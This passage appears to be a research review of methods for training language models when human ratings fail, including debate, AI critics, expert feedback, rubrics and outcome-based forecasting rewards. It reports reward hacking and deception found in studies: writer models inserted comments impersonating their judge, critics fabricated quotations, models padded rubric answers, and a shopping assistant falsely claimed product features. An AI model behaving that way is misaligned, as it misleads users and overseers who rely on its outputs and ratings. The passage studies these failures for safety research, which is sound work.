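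Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, kept the stories and the quotation check but used language models as debaters and advisers. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people on little-known developments in science and technology. About half started with a false belief about the topic. Some participants then read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, while others were given a single copy that argued for one answer.

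| Experiment | No help | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues (stories, human debaters) | not tested | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues (stories, model debaters) | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Carro and colleagues (science and technology) | 51% before the adviser, 41% before the debate | 49% | 58% |

Debate probably helped the judges of the stories partly by showing them evidence they couldn't otherwise see. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate's advantage weakened in experiments where the judge could see the passage.

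The comparison also makes debate look better than it should, because no sensible developer would use an adviser who is wrong half the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) mentions published criticism of this baseline, and an earlier experiment in which the strongest alternative to debate was a pair of advisers, one for each answer. So raters may benefit more from hearing both sides than from hearing the sides respond to each other.

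Carro and colleagues' result is less impressive than it sounds. An accuracy of 58% is not far above chance, and the people in the debate group started below 50%, so some of their improvement may be regression to the mean. Voting did better, with accuracy rising from 46% to 65% when the researchers pooled judges into small groups and weighted each vote by the judge's confidence. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards added nothing.

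In both experiments with model debaters, judges were right more often when they were confident. When Khan and colleagues excluded judgements made with less than 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained, and judges got 94% of those right. A similar cut-off raised accuracy in Carro and colleagues' experiment from 61% to 74%. A developer could likewise train only on comparisons that raters feel sure about after getting help.

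Debate may also help raters who start with strong opinions, like the client in the memo example. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with mainstream or sceptical views judged claims about COVID-19. Both groups were more accurate after a debate than after hearing from a single adviser. The adviser tended to make people more confident whether or not they were right, which would not help a client who already expects a default.

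### Critiques and evidence

A critique takes less work than a debate, and OpenAI tested critiques on the people who rated ChatGPT's answers. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model, CriticGPT, to find faults in code. To get code with known faults, they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs and describe them. CriticGPT caught many more of these bugs than contractors who reviewed the code, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience and spent about fifty minutes on each task.

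People who worked with CriticGPT wrote more thorough reviews than people who worked alone. Their reviews were no more thorough than CriticGPT's own, but they left out some of the nonexistent bugs it had reported.

The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called "flawless", most of which wasn't code. When it reported a problem, a person checked the answer again, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, a second rater gave answers first rated flawless a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers CriticGPT had flagged, but they suggest that raters miss many errors.

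In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind found that an AI assistant helped raters less when it gave its own verdict. The assistant splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, picks out exact quotations, explains its reasoning and gives a verdict on whether the sentence is accurate. The researchers showed different parts of this output to different groups of raters. They were most interested in the 280 sentences on which the assistant was least confident.

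Unaided raters judged 69% of these correctly. Raters who saw only the search results and quotations reached 73%, and this was the only kind of help that clearly improved accuracy. Raters who also saw the assistant's reasoning and verdict were correct about 85% of the time when the assistant was right, but they did worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. Showing raters two opposing cases, as in a one-round debate, made no difference, perhaps because they ignored the cases.

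For the credit memos, this suggests showing the rater the postponement clause and the banks' offers, but not the assistant's estimate of the chance of default. If the assistant makes the same mistake as memo A, the rater is then more likely to notice the mistake from the evidence.

### Training against a helped judge

In all these experiments, a person had help judging a fixed set of answers. In training, the model adapts to the person judging it and to any helpers. McAleese and colleagues assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better models, because testing this would have been too expensive. They warned that critics might remove some human biases but add new, consistent ones.

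Khan and colleagues came closer to testing this. They had each model write up to 16 versions of its arguments and used the most persuasive one, which mimics mild training pressure. More persuasive debaters made AI judges more accurate, because the debater defending the right answer benefited more, but more persuasive advisers made the judges less accurate. This is good evidence for the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but the arguments were about short stories, and software verified the quotations. Khan and colleagues admit that without that check, a dishonest debater could invent a different story.

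Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) went on to train a model on the verdicts of a judge helped by a critic, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. (RLAIF is like RLHF, but with a model as the rater.) One model both wrote solutions to competition-style mathematics problems and criticised them, while a weaker model judged whether each solution was right. The judge's votes gave the writer a score of r, and the critic got 1 − r. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

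Without a critic, the writer soon learned to fool the judge by inserting comments that impersonated it. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the writer's solutions contained such comments. The writer's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge kept roughly its initial reliability for much longer. The writer's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers, so the critic closed 45% of the gap. The steadier accuracy probably matters more than the two extra points, because a developer with no correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

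The critic also learned to fool the judge. Kenton and colleagues had told it to confirm correct solutions, but its reward favoured attacking every solution, and it learned to quibble about the wording of problems. In early runs it won nearly every time by writing at great length, until the researchers limited its critiques to 150 words. That limit is a serious drawback for credit analysis, where a critic may need more space to explain how a loan agreement works. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic routinely made up quotations, which a quotation check would have caught.

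In one of their side results, showing the judge two solutions to compare led to faster cheating than showing it one, which is bad news for ordinary ratings. In a similar experiment elsewhere, which Kenton and colleagues discuss, accuracy rose but the critic increasingly exploited the judge.

Elasky and colleagues studied when a critic helps an AI judge. In three of their five pairs of models, a critic clearly improved the judge's verdicts on code and logic puzzles, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. In these pairs, the critic was better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. In the other two pairs, neither was true and the critic didn't help. Nearly all the benefit came from the first critique, so developers may not need a long debate when judging finished answers. Further rounds may still help in training,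 though. Kenton and colleagues found that a rebuttal from the writer made up for much of the weakness of their weaker judge.

The judges in both papers were AI models, and the tasks were in mathematics and code, which have right answers. People may behave differently from AI judges. In Carro and colleagues' tests, debate helped people on average, but it helped some AI judges and hurt others.

### An expert's written feedback

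Training on work closer to an analyst's is rare. The best example is *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026). It considers a task that experts can judge well, but they can grade only a small fraction of what a model writes in training. Developers then need a cheaper grader, and Ye and Benton study how best to teach it with limited expert time.

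In one of their two experiments, Claude Haiku 4.5 received a proposal for AI safety research and wrote a 1,000-word plan for the best first experiment. Like a credit memo, such a plan has no answer key, and its quality depends on judgement about evidence. Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model, stood in for the human expert. It wrote a detailed report on each plan's strengths and weaknesses and then scored the plan out of 100. In the other experiment, Qwen3-8B, a small model, wrote short stories, and Claude Opus 4.1 took the expert's role.

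Training directly on the expert's scores, with up to about 100,000 graded samples, raised the average score by 18 points for plans and 39 for stories. Ye and Benton treated these as the largest possible gains and measured what share of them methods using fewer expert scores could achieve (the performance gap recovered). In every case, a model no stronger than the writer did the grading.

| How the weak grader learned | Plans | Stories |
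|---|---|---|
| Given only the expert's grading instructions | 39% | 8% |
| Given rubrics based on the expert's feedback | about 35%, with 30 times fewer expert samples | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned on fresh written feedback | 100%, with 10 times fewer | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer; 100%, with 3 times fewer |

To write each rubric, a strong model read ten examples graded by both the expert and the weak grader, then wrote a guide to help the weak grader match the expert. The researchers generated many rubrics this way and kept the three that produced grades closest to the expert's. The rubrics were a big improvement on stories, but on plans they did no better than the plain instructions, perhaps because Haiku could already roughly recognize a good plan. Rubrics written later in training hardly helped in either experiment.

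The researchers fine-tuned the grader on at least 3,000 examples to write the expert's critiques as well as the scores. They then trained the writer against this grader for a few hundred steps, asked the expert to critique the writer's latest work, updated the grader, and continued training. The updates are meant to limit over-optimisation as the writer's work drifts from the grader's earlier examples.

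Ye and Benton checked this by retraining the story writer from scratch with graders saved at different stages. Retraining with the grader that had seen critiques of only the writer's earliest stories did not recover the full gain, but retraining with the graders from the next two stages did. Those later graders had also seen more critiques in total, so freshness may not fully explain the difference.

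The written reasons also mattered. If an expert gives memo A 40 points and memo B 75, a grader given only the scores could attribute the difference to B's length, its list of events, its cautious tone or its lower figure. Training will then push the model toward whichever of these the grader rewards, and the model may start writing longer lists of events. If the expert also writes that memo A's 95% figure ignores the banks' offers, the grader can learn to check whether a memo considers such offers.

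On stories, a grader trained only on scores began to mislead the writer within 200 steps of every update, even though it had as many examples as the most successful grader. Training on critiques alone worked as well as training on critiques and scores. However, the grader trained on critiques also wrote a critique before scoring each new story, while the grader trained only on scores gave a number immediately, so some of the advantage may come from thinking before scoring. Ye and Benton didn't run this comparison on research plans.

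The method depends on a good expert, because its target was the expert's score and it would pass on the expert's mistakes too. Human experts are slower than Claude and probably less consistent. At an hour per memo, one person would need about a year and a half to write the first 3,000 critiques. The results also come from two tasks, with only one or two runs of each method. Even so, they are encouraging for a firm that has a few excellent analysts and can spare some of their time.

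### How models exploit rubrics

A rubric lists what an answer should contain, so a model can exploit it by including those things without improving the answer. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separates two causes of this in medical and scientific questions: a grader that applies the rubric badly, and a rubric that leaves out something important.

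When a weak grader scored medical answers during training, the share of newly earned points that three stronger models all rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With a strong grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. The weak grader's most common mistake was to give full points for meeting half of a requirement. If a rubric for a credit memo asked for a possible new loan and its likelihood, a grader making this mistake would give full points to a memo that mentioned only the loan.

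A strong grader didn't solve the other problem. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that a grader using Mahmoud and colleagues' rubrics preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without the rubrics preferred the original model's on 78.4%. About 90% of the points were for stating particular things, so the model learned to write longer answers with more claims. Mahmoud and colleagues also report that the answers became less factually correct and less relevant. The judges without rubrics were also models, so they may have had biases, such as favoring short answers.

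A model trained on the credit rubric above might list twenty far-fetched ways for the firm to survive, earn the points for them and still put the chance of default at 95%. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes randomly leaving out some criteria at each training step, so that a fixed template no longer reliably scores well. That should help with tricks aimed at particular criteria, but it can't add a criterion the expert forgot. Experts would have to read the trained model's memos and mark down the new tricks, much as they do in Ye and Benton's method.

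### Long arguments and shared mistakes

A debater can also win by making a false argument too long to refute. Suppose memo A's 95% comes from a spreadsheet with two hundred assumptions. The other debater may know from similar firms that the figure is too high, but be unable to find the wrong assumption. Each assumption looks reasonable to the rater, so the rater sides with memo A. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

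Elasky and colleagues mention one proposed answer, called prover-estimator debate. Roughly, one model breaks its claim into parts and a second model estimates how likely each part is to be true, so the second model doesn't have to find the exact error. This is still mostly theory. A simpler rule would give no credit for an argument that nobody can check in the time available, but that would also penalise sound analysis of a complicated firm.

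The other worry is that helpers may make the same mistakes as the model they check. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) bases its guarantees on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person makes a mistake carrying it out. If those rates are 20% and 10%, a false claim gets past one check at most 30% of the time, and past three independent checks at most 2.7% of the time. But if the checks all miss the same kind of claim, the second and third add almost nothing. For example, a critic that learned about credit from the same textbooks as memo A's author may find nothing wrong with the memo's 95%.

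Using different models should help, and some evidence suggests it does. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, panels of seven AI judges drawn from different models improved from 58% to 64% by discussing a case, while panels of seven copies of one model got slightly worse. In the panels of copies, outnumbered judges gave up their answer more often when they were right than when they were wrong. Models from different companies still learn from much of the same text, so mixing them reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

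### What the person adds

Raters can improve accuracy even when the assistant is better than they are. Across Jain and colleagues' 1,918 sentences, individual raters were right 75.1% of the time and the assistant 87.7%. The assistant's confidence was a good guide to its accuracy, so the researchers let it decide when its confidence was above 62% and had people vote on the rest, about 15% of the sentences. This raised accuracy to 89.3%, and giving those people the search results and quotations raised it to 91.3%.

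In a later round, when the raters had more practice, their accuracy without help had risen to 82.7%, and the search results and quotations no longer made a clear difference. Seeing the assistant's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made raters less accurate on the hard cases. Developers would have to keep testing whether their help improves raters' accuracy.

Dividing the work this way would suit credit memos. The assistant could check the sums and quotations, and an experienced analyst could judge how likely the banks are to lend. But Jain and colleagues chose their 62% cut-off using sentences whose accuracy they already knew. A developer would need old credit cases with known outcomes to choose a cut-off for forecasts.

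## The view that outcomes should replace ratings

The fourth view is that developers should score a model's conclusions against what happens instead of asking people whether the conclusions look right. Once the firm has repaid its debt or defaulted, a formula can compare the forecast with the outcome. A confident tone then doesn't raise the score, even if raters like it. This approach works only if the formula rewards honest probabilities and later events settle the question.

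### Scoring a probability

Simply counting correct calls would not work, because memos A and B would get the same score whatever happened. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) points out that a reward for correctness alone doesn't distinguish a confident error from a cautious guess, so training on it can worsen calibration even as accuracy improves.

A proper scoring rule is a formula under which forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. The best known is the Brier score, from 1950:

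penalty = (p − y)²

Here p is the forecast, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the firm's true chance of default is 70%, the expected penalty is

0.7 × (1 − p)² + 0.3 × p² = 0.21 + (p − 0.7)²

The 0.21 comes from the uncertainty of the event, so no forecaster can avoid it. The second term is the added penalty for reporting a probability other than 70%. Memo B's expected penalty is therefore 0.21 and memo A's is about 0.27, even if every rater prefers A.

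The squaring is essential. If the penalty were the plain distance between p and y, its expected value would be 0.7 − 0.4p. Memo A would then beat memo B, and a forecast of 100% would beat both.

But the honest forecast, memo B's, gets a lower penalty only on average. If the firm defaults, memo A does better, with a penalty of 0.0025 against B's 0.09. If the firm survives, B does better by a wider margin, with 0.49 against A's 0.90. It takes about 54 similar firms before B's expected lead is twice its standard error. That is a lot of firms for a client, but a developer with thousands of old cases has far more than it needs.

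### Rewarding calibrated answers

Many questions have a definite answer that a model may or may not know. For these, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model give both an answer and its confidence q that the answer was right. They then rewarded it with

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model might seem able to cheat by giving an obviously wrong answer with 0% confidence, which incurs no penalty. But if an answer has a probability p of being right and the model honestly reports q = p, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p), which equals p². The likeliest answer therefore always pays best.

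Damani and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 20,000 questions that require facts from more than one paragraph. They removed some or all of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. They measured calibration error by grouping answers with similar confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. A model trained only on correctness got 63.0% of the answers right, with a calibration error of 0.37. Training with the new reward gave almost the same accuracy, 62.1%, but reduced the calibration error to 0.03.

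The reward is less effective on hard questions. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used it to train a model on questions such as who would become Ukraine's next prime minister. The model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence on about 40% of questions, because a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns only 0.01 on average. When the researchers added a point for each correct answer, the same guess earned 0.11 on average. The model then answered "Unknown" only about 4% of the time, and its accuracy rose without any loss on the Brier score.

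Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue that training for accuracy fundamentally conflicts with training for calibration. This is compatible with the p² result that the best possible model is both accurate and calibrated, because a training step that improves one can still harm the other before the model reaches that point. They trained the model's reasoning and its stated confidence separately, which matched the accuracy of ordinary training and reduced overconfidence in mathematics and programming.

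### Training on events that have happened

Forecasting is closer to an analyst's job. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) collected 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events. They gave a 14-billion-parameter model news headlines from before a chosen date, asked it for a probability, and used the negative of the Brier penalty as the reward. In a second round they added 100,000 software-generated questions.

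More recently, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues trained a larger model on 7,076 questions drawn from the news (*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, 2026). Ye, Zhang and colleagues used 1,028 events to train a model that searches for its own evidence (*AlphaBet*, 2026).

| Experiment | Brier score before training | Brier score after training | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues, 2025 | 0.215 | 0.190 | OpenAI's o1, 0.202; market prices, 0.151 |
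| Turtel and colleagues, 2026 | 0.186 | 0.165 | the same forecast for every question, 0.204 |
| Ye and colleagues, 2026 | 0.731 | 0.626 | Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.624 |

Lower scores are better, but only scores in the same row are comparable. The last row also adds up the penalties for several possible outcomes per question. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* notes that a perfect record is unimpressive if the questions are as easy as whether the sun will rise. The 0.190 comes from combining seven forecasts per question, which may explain part of the lead over o1.

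Training seems to have improved the models' calibration more than their ability to tell which events would happen. In the second row, 28.5% of the events happened, and a forecaster who gave 28.5% every time would score 0.204. The untrained model did only slightly better. Training roughly halved its calibration error, from 0.110 to 0.057. But across pairs of one event that happened and one that didn't, the model gave the higher probability to the one that happened 72% of the time before training and 75% afterwards.

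Ye and colleagues separated the two kinds of improvement by giving the same articles to the model before and after training. On those articles, training improved the Brier score by about 0.06. The trained model also found better articles, but these improved the score by only 0.011 to 0.016, whichever model read them. A client deciding between memos A and B needs the improvement in confidence, but it would be less useful to a client who wants to know which of two firms is riskier.

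Other papers also report gains. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) improved a 32-billion-parameter model's Brier score by 27%, and it overtook a model seven times its size. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a small search agent on just over 2,100 Polymarket questions, and it beat all four leading models they tested, including Claude Opus 4.5.

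Betting markets still forecast better than the trained models in the experiments that included them. On average, the model that Ye and colleagues trained gave the actual outcome about two-thirds of the probability that the crowd had given it, up from about half before training. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) argues that single outcomes are too noisy to learn from and that prices in busy markets work better. A price of 70 cents gives the model much more information than the fact that a firm defaulted. But a price is also a collective opinion, and *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that it can include herding and other errors by bettors. A model that learns from prices could therefore again learn mistakes that people share.

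### How the training algorithm can undo the rule

A proper scoring rule doesn't guarantee honest forecasts if the training algorithm changes the rewards. A popular algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several answers to a question and subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. It usually then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so that easy and hard questions have similar influence.

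Ye and colleagues show that this division can shift the probability the model learns to report. In effect, it divides the probability of each outcome by how much the drafts' scores vary when that outcome occurs. Suppose a model's drafts about the firm all give figures close to 70%. If the firm survives, small differences between the drafts change their scores more than twice as much as they would after a default, in a ratio of 1.4 to 0.6. Training then aims at

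(0.7 / 0.6) / (0.7 / 0.6 + 0.3 / 1.4) ≈ 84%

Once the drafts reach 84%, the same calculation gives a higher target, and the process ends at 100%. A model trained this way would move from memo B to memo A and then past it, although the rule itself favours B.

This seems to happen in practice. Turtel and colleagues trained a model in 2025 with and without the division. With it, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% without it. One forecast made with the division gave a probability of exactly zero that Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" twenty times at a press event. In controlled tests by Ye and colleagues, the division made forecasts overconfident but hardly changed how often the outcome the model rated most likely occurred, so a developer who only counted correct calls would have missed the problem.

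### How well AI forecasts in late 2026

The forecasting website Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that their lead had shrunk to 1.25 points by spring 2026 and 0.26 by summer. The summer lead is far too small to distinguish from luck (p = 0.935). Professionals still took the top four individual places.

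In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced a similar result on its own benchmark, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Superforecasters are people with an exceptional forecasting record. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that on 20 August a bot was leading the Metaculus Cup, which is open to both people and bots. AFP reported in October that AI systems had finished first and second, the first time an AI had won.

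A model can therefore be about as accurate as very good human forecasters on questions that events will settle. These contests don't show how much training on outcomes contributed to that accuracy. Bots can also differ in their underlying model, their access to news and the way they combine forecasts, and none of the contests compared the same bot with and without training on outcomes. De Neufville links the progress to growing computation. The controlled experiments above are better evidence of the effect of training on outcomes.

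### Ratings with hindsight

Developers can also keep human ratings but collect them later, after the rater has seen the consequences. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a shopping assistant. The assistant had access to the features of three products, while the customer had to ask about them. A customer who bought nothing got a utility of 0, and one who bought a product without the required feature got −1. A suitable purchase was worth up to 1, depending on the price.

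Language models played the customers during training. When they rated the assistant straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose but utility fell below zero. The assistant had learned to claim, for example, that a television had 8K resolution when it didn't. In the other version, the customers rated the assistant only after a model had simulated what followed the purchase, and both satisfaction and utility rose.

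Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use the trained assistants:

| Assistant trained on | Rating before the outcome (of 5) | Rating after the outcome (of 5) | Utility | Purchases regretted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight ratings | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

People could hardly tell the assistants apart until they learned what they had bought. The simulated outcomes don't have to be perfectly accurate, because the assistant can't influence them by what it tells the customer and so has no incentive to raise false hopes.

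A television either has 8K resolution or it doesn't, so a buyer can discover a false claim about it after one purchase. A default forecast is harder to judge in hindsight, because memo A will look better whenever the firm defaults. If A wins 70% of the comparisons made after the event, the Bradley–Terry formula puts it ahead by 0.85 points. The Brier score avoids this problem because it measures how badly A does when the firm survives, rather than only which memo won each comparison.

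Raters could instead look at an analyst's record over many firms. A developer could also show them ten simulated futures, with the firm defaulting in seven of them, which would make a 95% forecast of default look too high. But the number of defaults would depend on the simulating model's estimate of the risk, so the ratings could be no better calibrated than that model.

### Slow and rare outcomes

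Outcomes take time, and some cost a lot to produce. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) wanted to train a model to propose better ways of building language models. Testing each proposal meant training a new model. They estimated that 25,600 tests would take over a million hours of computing and cost more than $16 million.

Lin and colleagues therefore had another model predict the results from records of real experiments, and used its predictions as the reward. With a fixed set of records, the predictor eventually ranked proposals worse than chance, because training kept finding proposals that the predictor overrated. They largely prevented this by regularly testing the proposals the predictor rated highest and adding the real results to its records.

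A firm could similarly use a predictor of defaults to score new credit memos. To keep the predictor accurate, the firm would need new outcomes for the memos that scored best, but if a debt is due in five years, its outcome would come too late. Earlier events, such as a missed interest payment, would help, but a borrower can miss a payment and recover.

Developers can also get more from each outcome by having the model forecast it on several dates. Ye and colleagues turned 1,028 events into 3,965 forecasts this way. This lowered the Brier score to 0.626, from 0.668 with one date per event. The benefit was largest for forecasts made more than two weeks ahead. However, four forecasts of one default still draw on only one outcome.

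Rare events are a bigger problem. Suppose a bank has a 1% chance of failing in a given year, and one analyst says 1% while another says 3%. The 1% forecast has a lower squared error by only 0.0004 on average, and it would take about 400 independent cases for that difference to reach twice its standard error. Banks tend to fail together in a crisis, so 400 banks in the same country would provide much less evidence than 400 independent cases.

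### Leaked answers

Old cases are quick to use because their outcomes are known, but the answers can leak into the questions. When Chandak and colleagues had software write questions from news articles, over 40% of the questions it selected contained the answer. Training on uncorrected questions made the model worse at forecasting, perhaps because it learned to look for the answer in the text. The researchers rewrote or discarded such questions. They started with 745,000 questions and ended up with about 52,000.

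A model may also have read about an event during pretraining. Ye and colleagues avoided this by using only events that happened after their model's release, but that set of events goes out of date when a newer model is released. In 2025, Turtel and colleagues showed their model each question only once, in order of forecast date. When questions were repeated, the model memorised the outcomes.

The choice of cases can leak information too. If a question asks whether something will happen before a distant deadline, an early answer is usually yes, because no usually can't be confirmed until the deadline. A set of recently settled questions therefore contains too many events that happened. A bank that trained a model on its closed loan files could make the same mistake. The files would include loans that defaulted early but leave out many sound loans that were still being repaid, so the model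 would learn to expect too many defaults. Turtel and colleagues addressed this in their test by using only questions whose original deadline had passed.

### Right answers for wrong reasons

Good analysis also needs sound reasons, which can't be graded directly from outcomes. In 2026, Turtel and colleagues rewarded only the final probability. Their model wrote about 1,090 tokens per answer when trained with the Brier score and about 450 when trained with a rule based on logarithms, yet the two were almost equally accurate. The reward didn't depend on how much of its reasoning the model showed the reader, or on whether that reasoning made sense.

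A model's writing can deteriorate badly if nothing checks it. In 2025, Turtel and colleagues got some answers that switched between English and Chinese mid-sentence or contained gibberish. They added an automatic grader that deducted points for this and could reward a good explanation. So even a model trained on outcomes needed a grader for its writing, and that grader could be fooled like any other.

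A lucky forecast can also reinforce bad reasoning. If a memo predicts default because the firm's name sounds unfortunate, it still scores well if the firm defaults. Over thousands of firms, poor reasons should score worse than better ones because they fail more often. But a reason may work throughout the training data and then stop working, such as a rule of thumb about interest rates that held only while rates were low. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* raises the related concern that rewarding a model for a single realised outcome can teach it to rationalise outcomes in its reasoning.

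### Questions that never resolve

Many conclusions in a report never get a score. Turtel and colleagues excluded every question they couldn't settle unambiguously, and Chandak and colleagues left out long written forecasts because it is unclear how to grade them. The evidence so far therefore comes from the questions that were easiest to score. A client may care more about questions that are harder to score, such as why a firm is in trouble or what would have happened under different managers.

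Reports can also change the events they predict. If a bank reads memo A and refuses a new loan, the memo may help cause the default, and the outcome would make 95% look better justified than it was. For questions like these, developers still need expert ratings or rubrics.

### Does accuracy carry over?

Training on outcomes would be much more useful if it also improved answers that nobody can check. Some evidence suggests that calibration carries over to new subjects. Damani and colleagues tested their model on six kinds of question that it hadn't trained on. Its calibration error was 0.21, compared with 0.40 for the untrained model and 0.46 for one trained only on correctness. But 0.21 is seven times its error on familiar questions.

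*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a model that learned calibration from mathematics alone. On obscure factual questions it got very few answers right, but it was about as well calibrated as leading models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. Chandak and colleagues found that training on forecasts improved calibration on science and general knowledge tests. The shopping assistant trained on hindsight ratings made up fewer facts on general tests, but its sycophancy score barely improved, from 0.685 to 0.667 (lower is better).

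On new subjects, the training by Damani and colleagues mostly improved the model's confidence estimates. Accuracy changed little, at 56.2% for the trained model and 53.3% for the untrained one. Better confidence estimates would still help with memos A and B, which differ only in their confidence.

All these tests used questions with known answers, because researchers need the answers to measure accuracy. No published experiment seems to have tested whether the improvement extends to questions that people can't check. The closest result comes from Chandak and colleagues, who studied forecasts of events up to 2028 that nobody could score yet. They found that training made these forecasts more consistent with one another, by 44% on one measure and 19% on another, though consistent forecasts can all be wrong.

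A better test would use answers that exist but nobody involved in the training can see. For example, researchers could train a model on forecasts, ask it why a government made a decision, and compare its answer with secret records once the archives open. The model might behave differently if it could tell which questions had hidden answers, so those questions would have to look like all the others.

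### Training a model to seek the truth

In *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to*, AI safety researcher Josh Clymer proposes a way to train models on questions without known answers. People would grade how a model investigates a question instead of whether they agree with its conclusion. They would check whether it revises its conclusions appropriately when it finds new evidence and identifies the important uncertainties. Clymer compares the graders to sweepers in curling, who guide a moving stone without placing it on the target.

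Developers would choose questions on which graders have no strong views, so that graders don't reward answers for agreeing with them. Clymer's example is how student loan policies affect university enrolment, rather than whether guns should be legal. Developers could also train several models under slightly different conditions and have them debate. The developers would then test the method on evidence held back from training, for instance by checking whether the models make better forecasts than people or rediscover recent research results.

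Neutral questions should help with the client who is already sure of a default. They wouldn't remove graders' liking for confident wording, because a grader who has never heard of the firm can still be impressed by 95%. Clymer admits that some bias would remain, citing a conservative who has no view on the minimum wage but still leans towards small government. His goal is a model that reaches better conclusions than people would, which doesn't require perfect graders.

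Grading the process also assumes that graders can recognise a good process. In the tournament that Karvetski and colleagues analysed, ratings only moderately predicted who forecast well. Clymer's tests on held-back evidence are therefore essential to the plan. If the models that graders prefer don't forecast better, the graders are rewarding the wrong habits.

The proposal requires that the model not already be "egregiously misaligned". Clymer means that it should mostly try to do its job, as most people do. A little sycophancy would be acceptable, but a model that was working out how to get the highest score would follow good research habits only while graders could check them. Clymer thinks it plausible that models will be extremely sycophantic by default, so developers would need a separate way to rule this out. One critic adds that a model may be able to tell original research from work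 that people know how to evaluate, unless developers severely restrict what it knows.

Eliezer Yudkowsky raised the underlying difficulty with Clymer in the comments on an earlier essay, *how might we safely pass the buck to ai*. He imagines that in 2020 Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, wants to train an AI to tell it whether its forecasts about AI are groundless. The foundation can use only its own writing and its own judges. Whenever it holds an essay contest on what it is getting wrong, the judges give the prize to someone who says the risk is even smaller than the foundation thinks. Yudkowsky asks how approval from those judges could produce an AI that knows better than they do. He argues that training works when people can verify a solution, and that otherwise it rewards answers that exploit the verifiers' flaws.

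Clymer first proposed a chain of simulated experts. A model that imitates an expert working for three months would help build one that imitates six months of work, and so on, with each model checking that the next was not faking. Another commenter objected that many short efforts can't always replace a long one, and that combining safe parts doesn't necessarily make a safe whole. Clymer replied that the chain was only an illustration. He expects developers to train models mainly on tasks with known answers, then add a little training in which people get help with their judgements.

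That reply brings the argument back to whether skill on checkable questions carries over. Clymer thinks it will if the model is honestly trying, and he agrees that making sure of this is most of the work. Yudkowsky doubts that developers could keep such a capable model from becoming dangerous.

Mistakes that raters share are easier to correct in credit analysis. If a bank's experts all believed that property loans were safe, a record of defaults could correct a model that had learned to agree with them. But the experts might be just as wrong about why the borrowers defaulted, and later events might not reveal that mistake.
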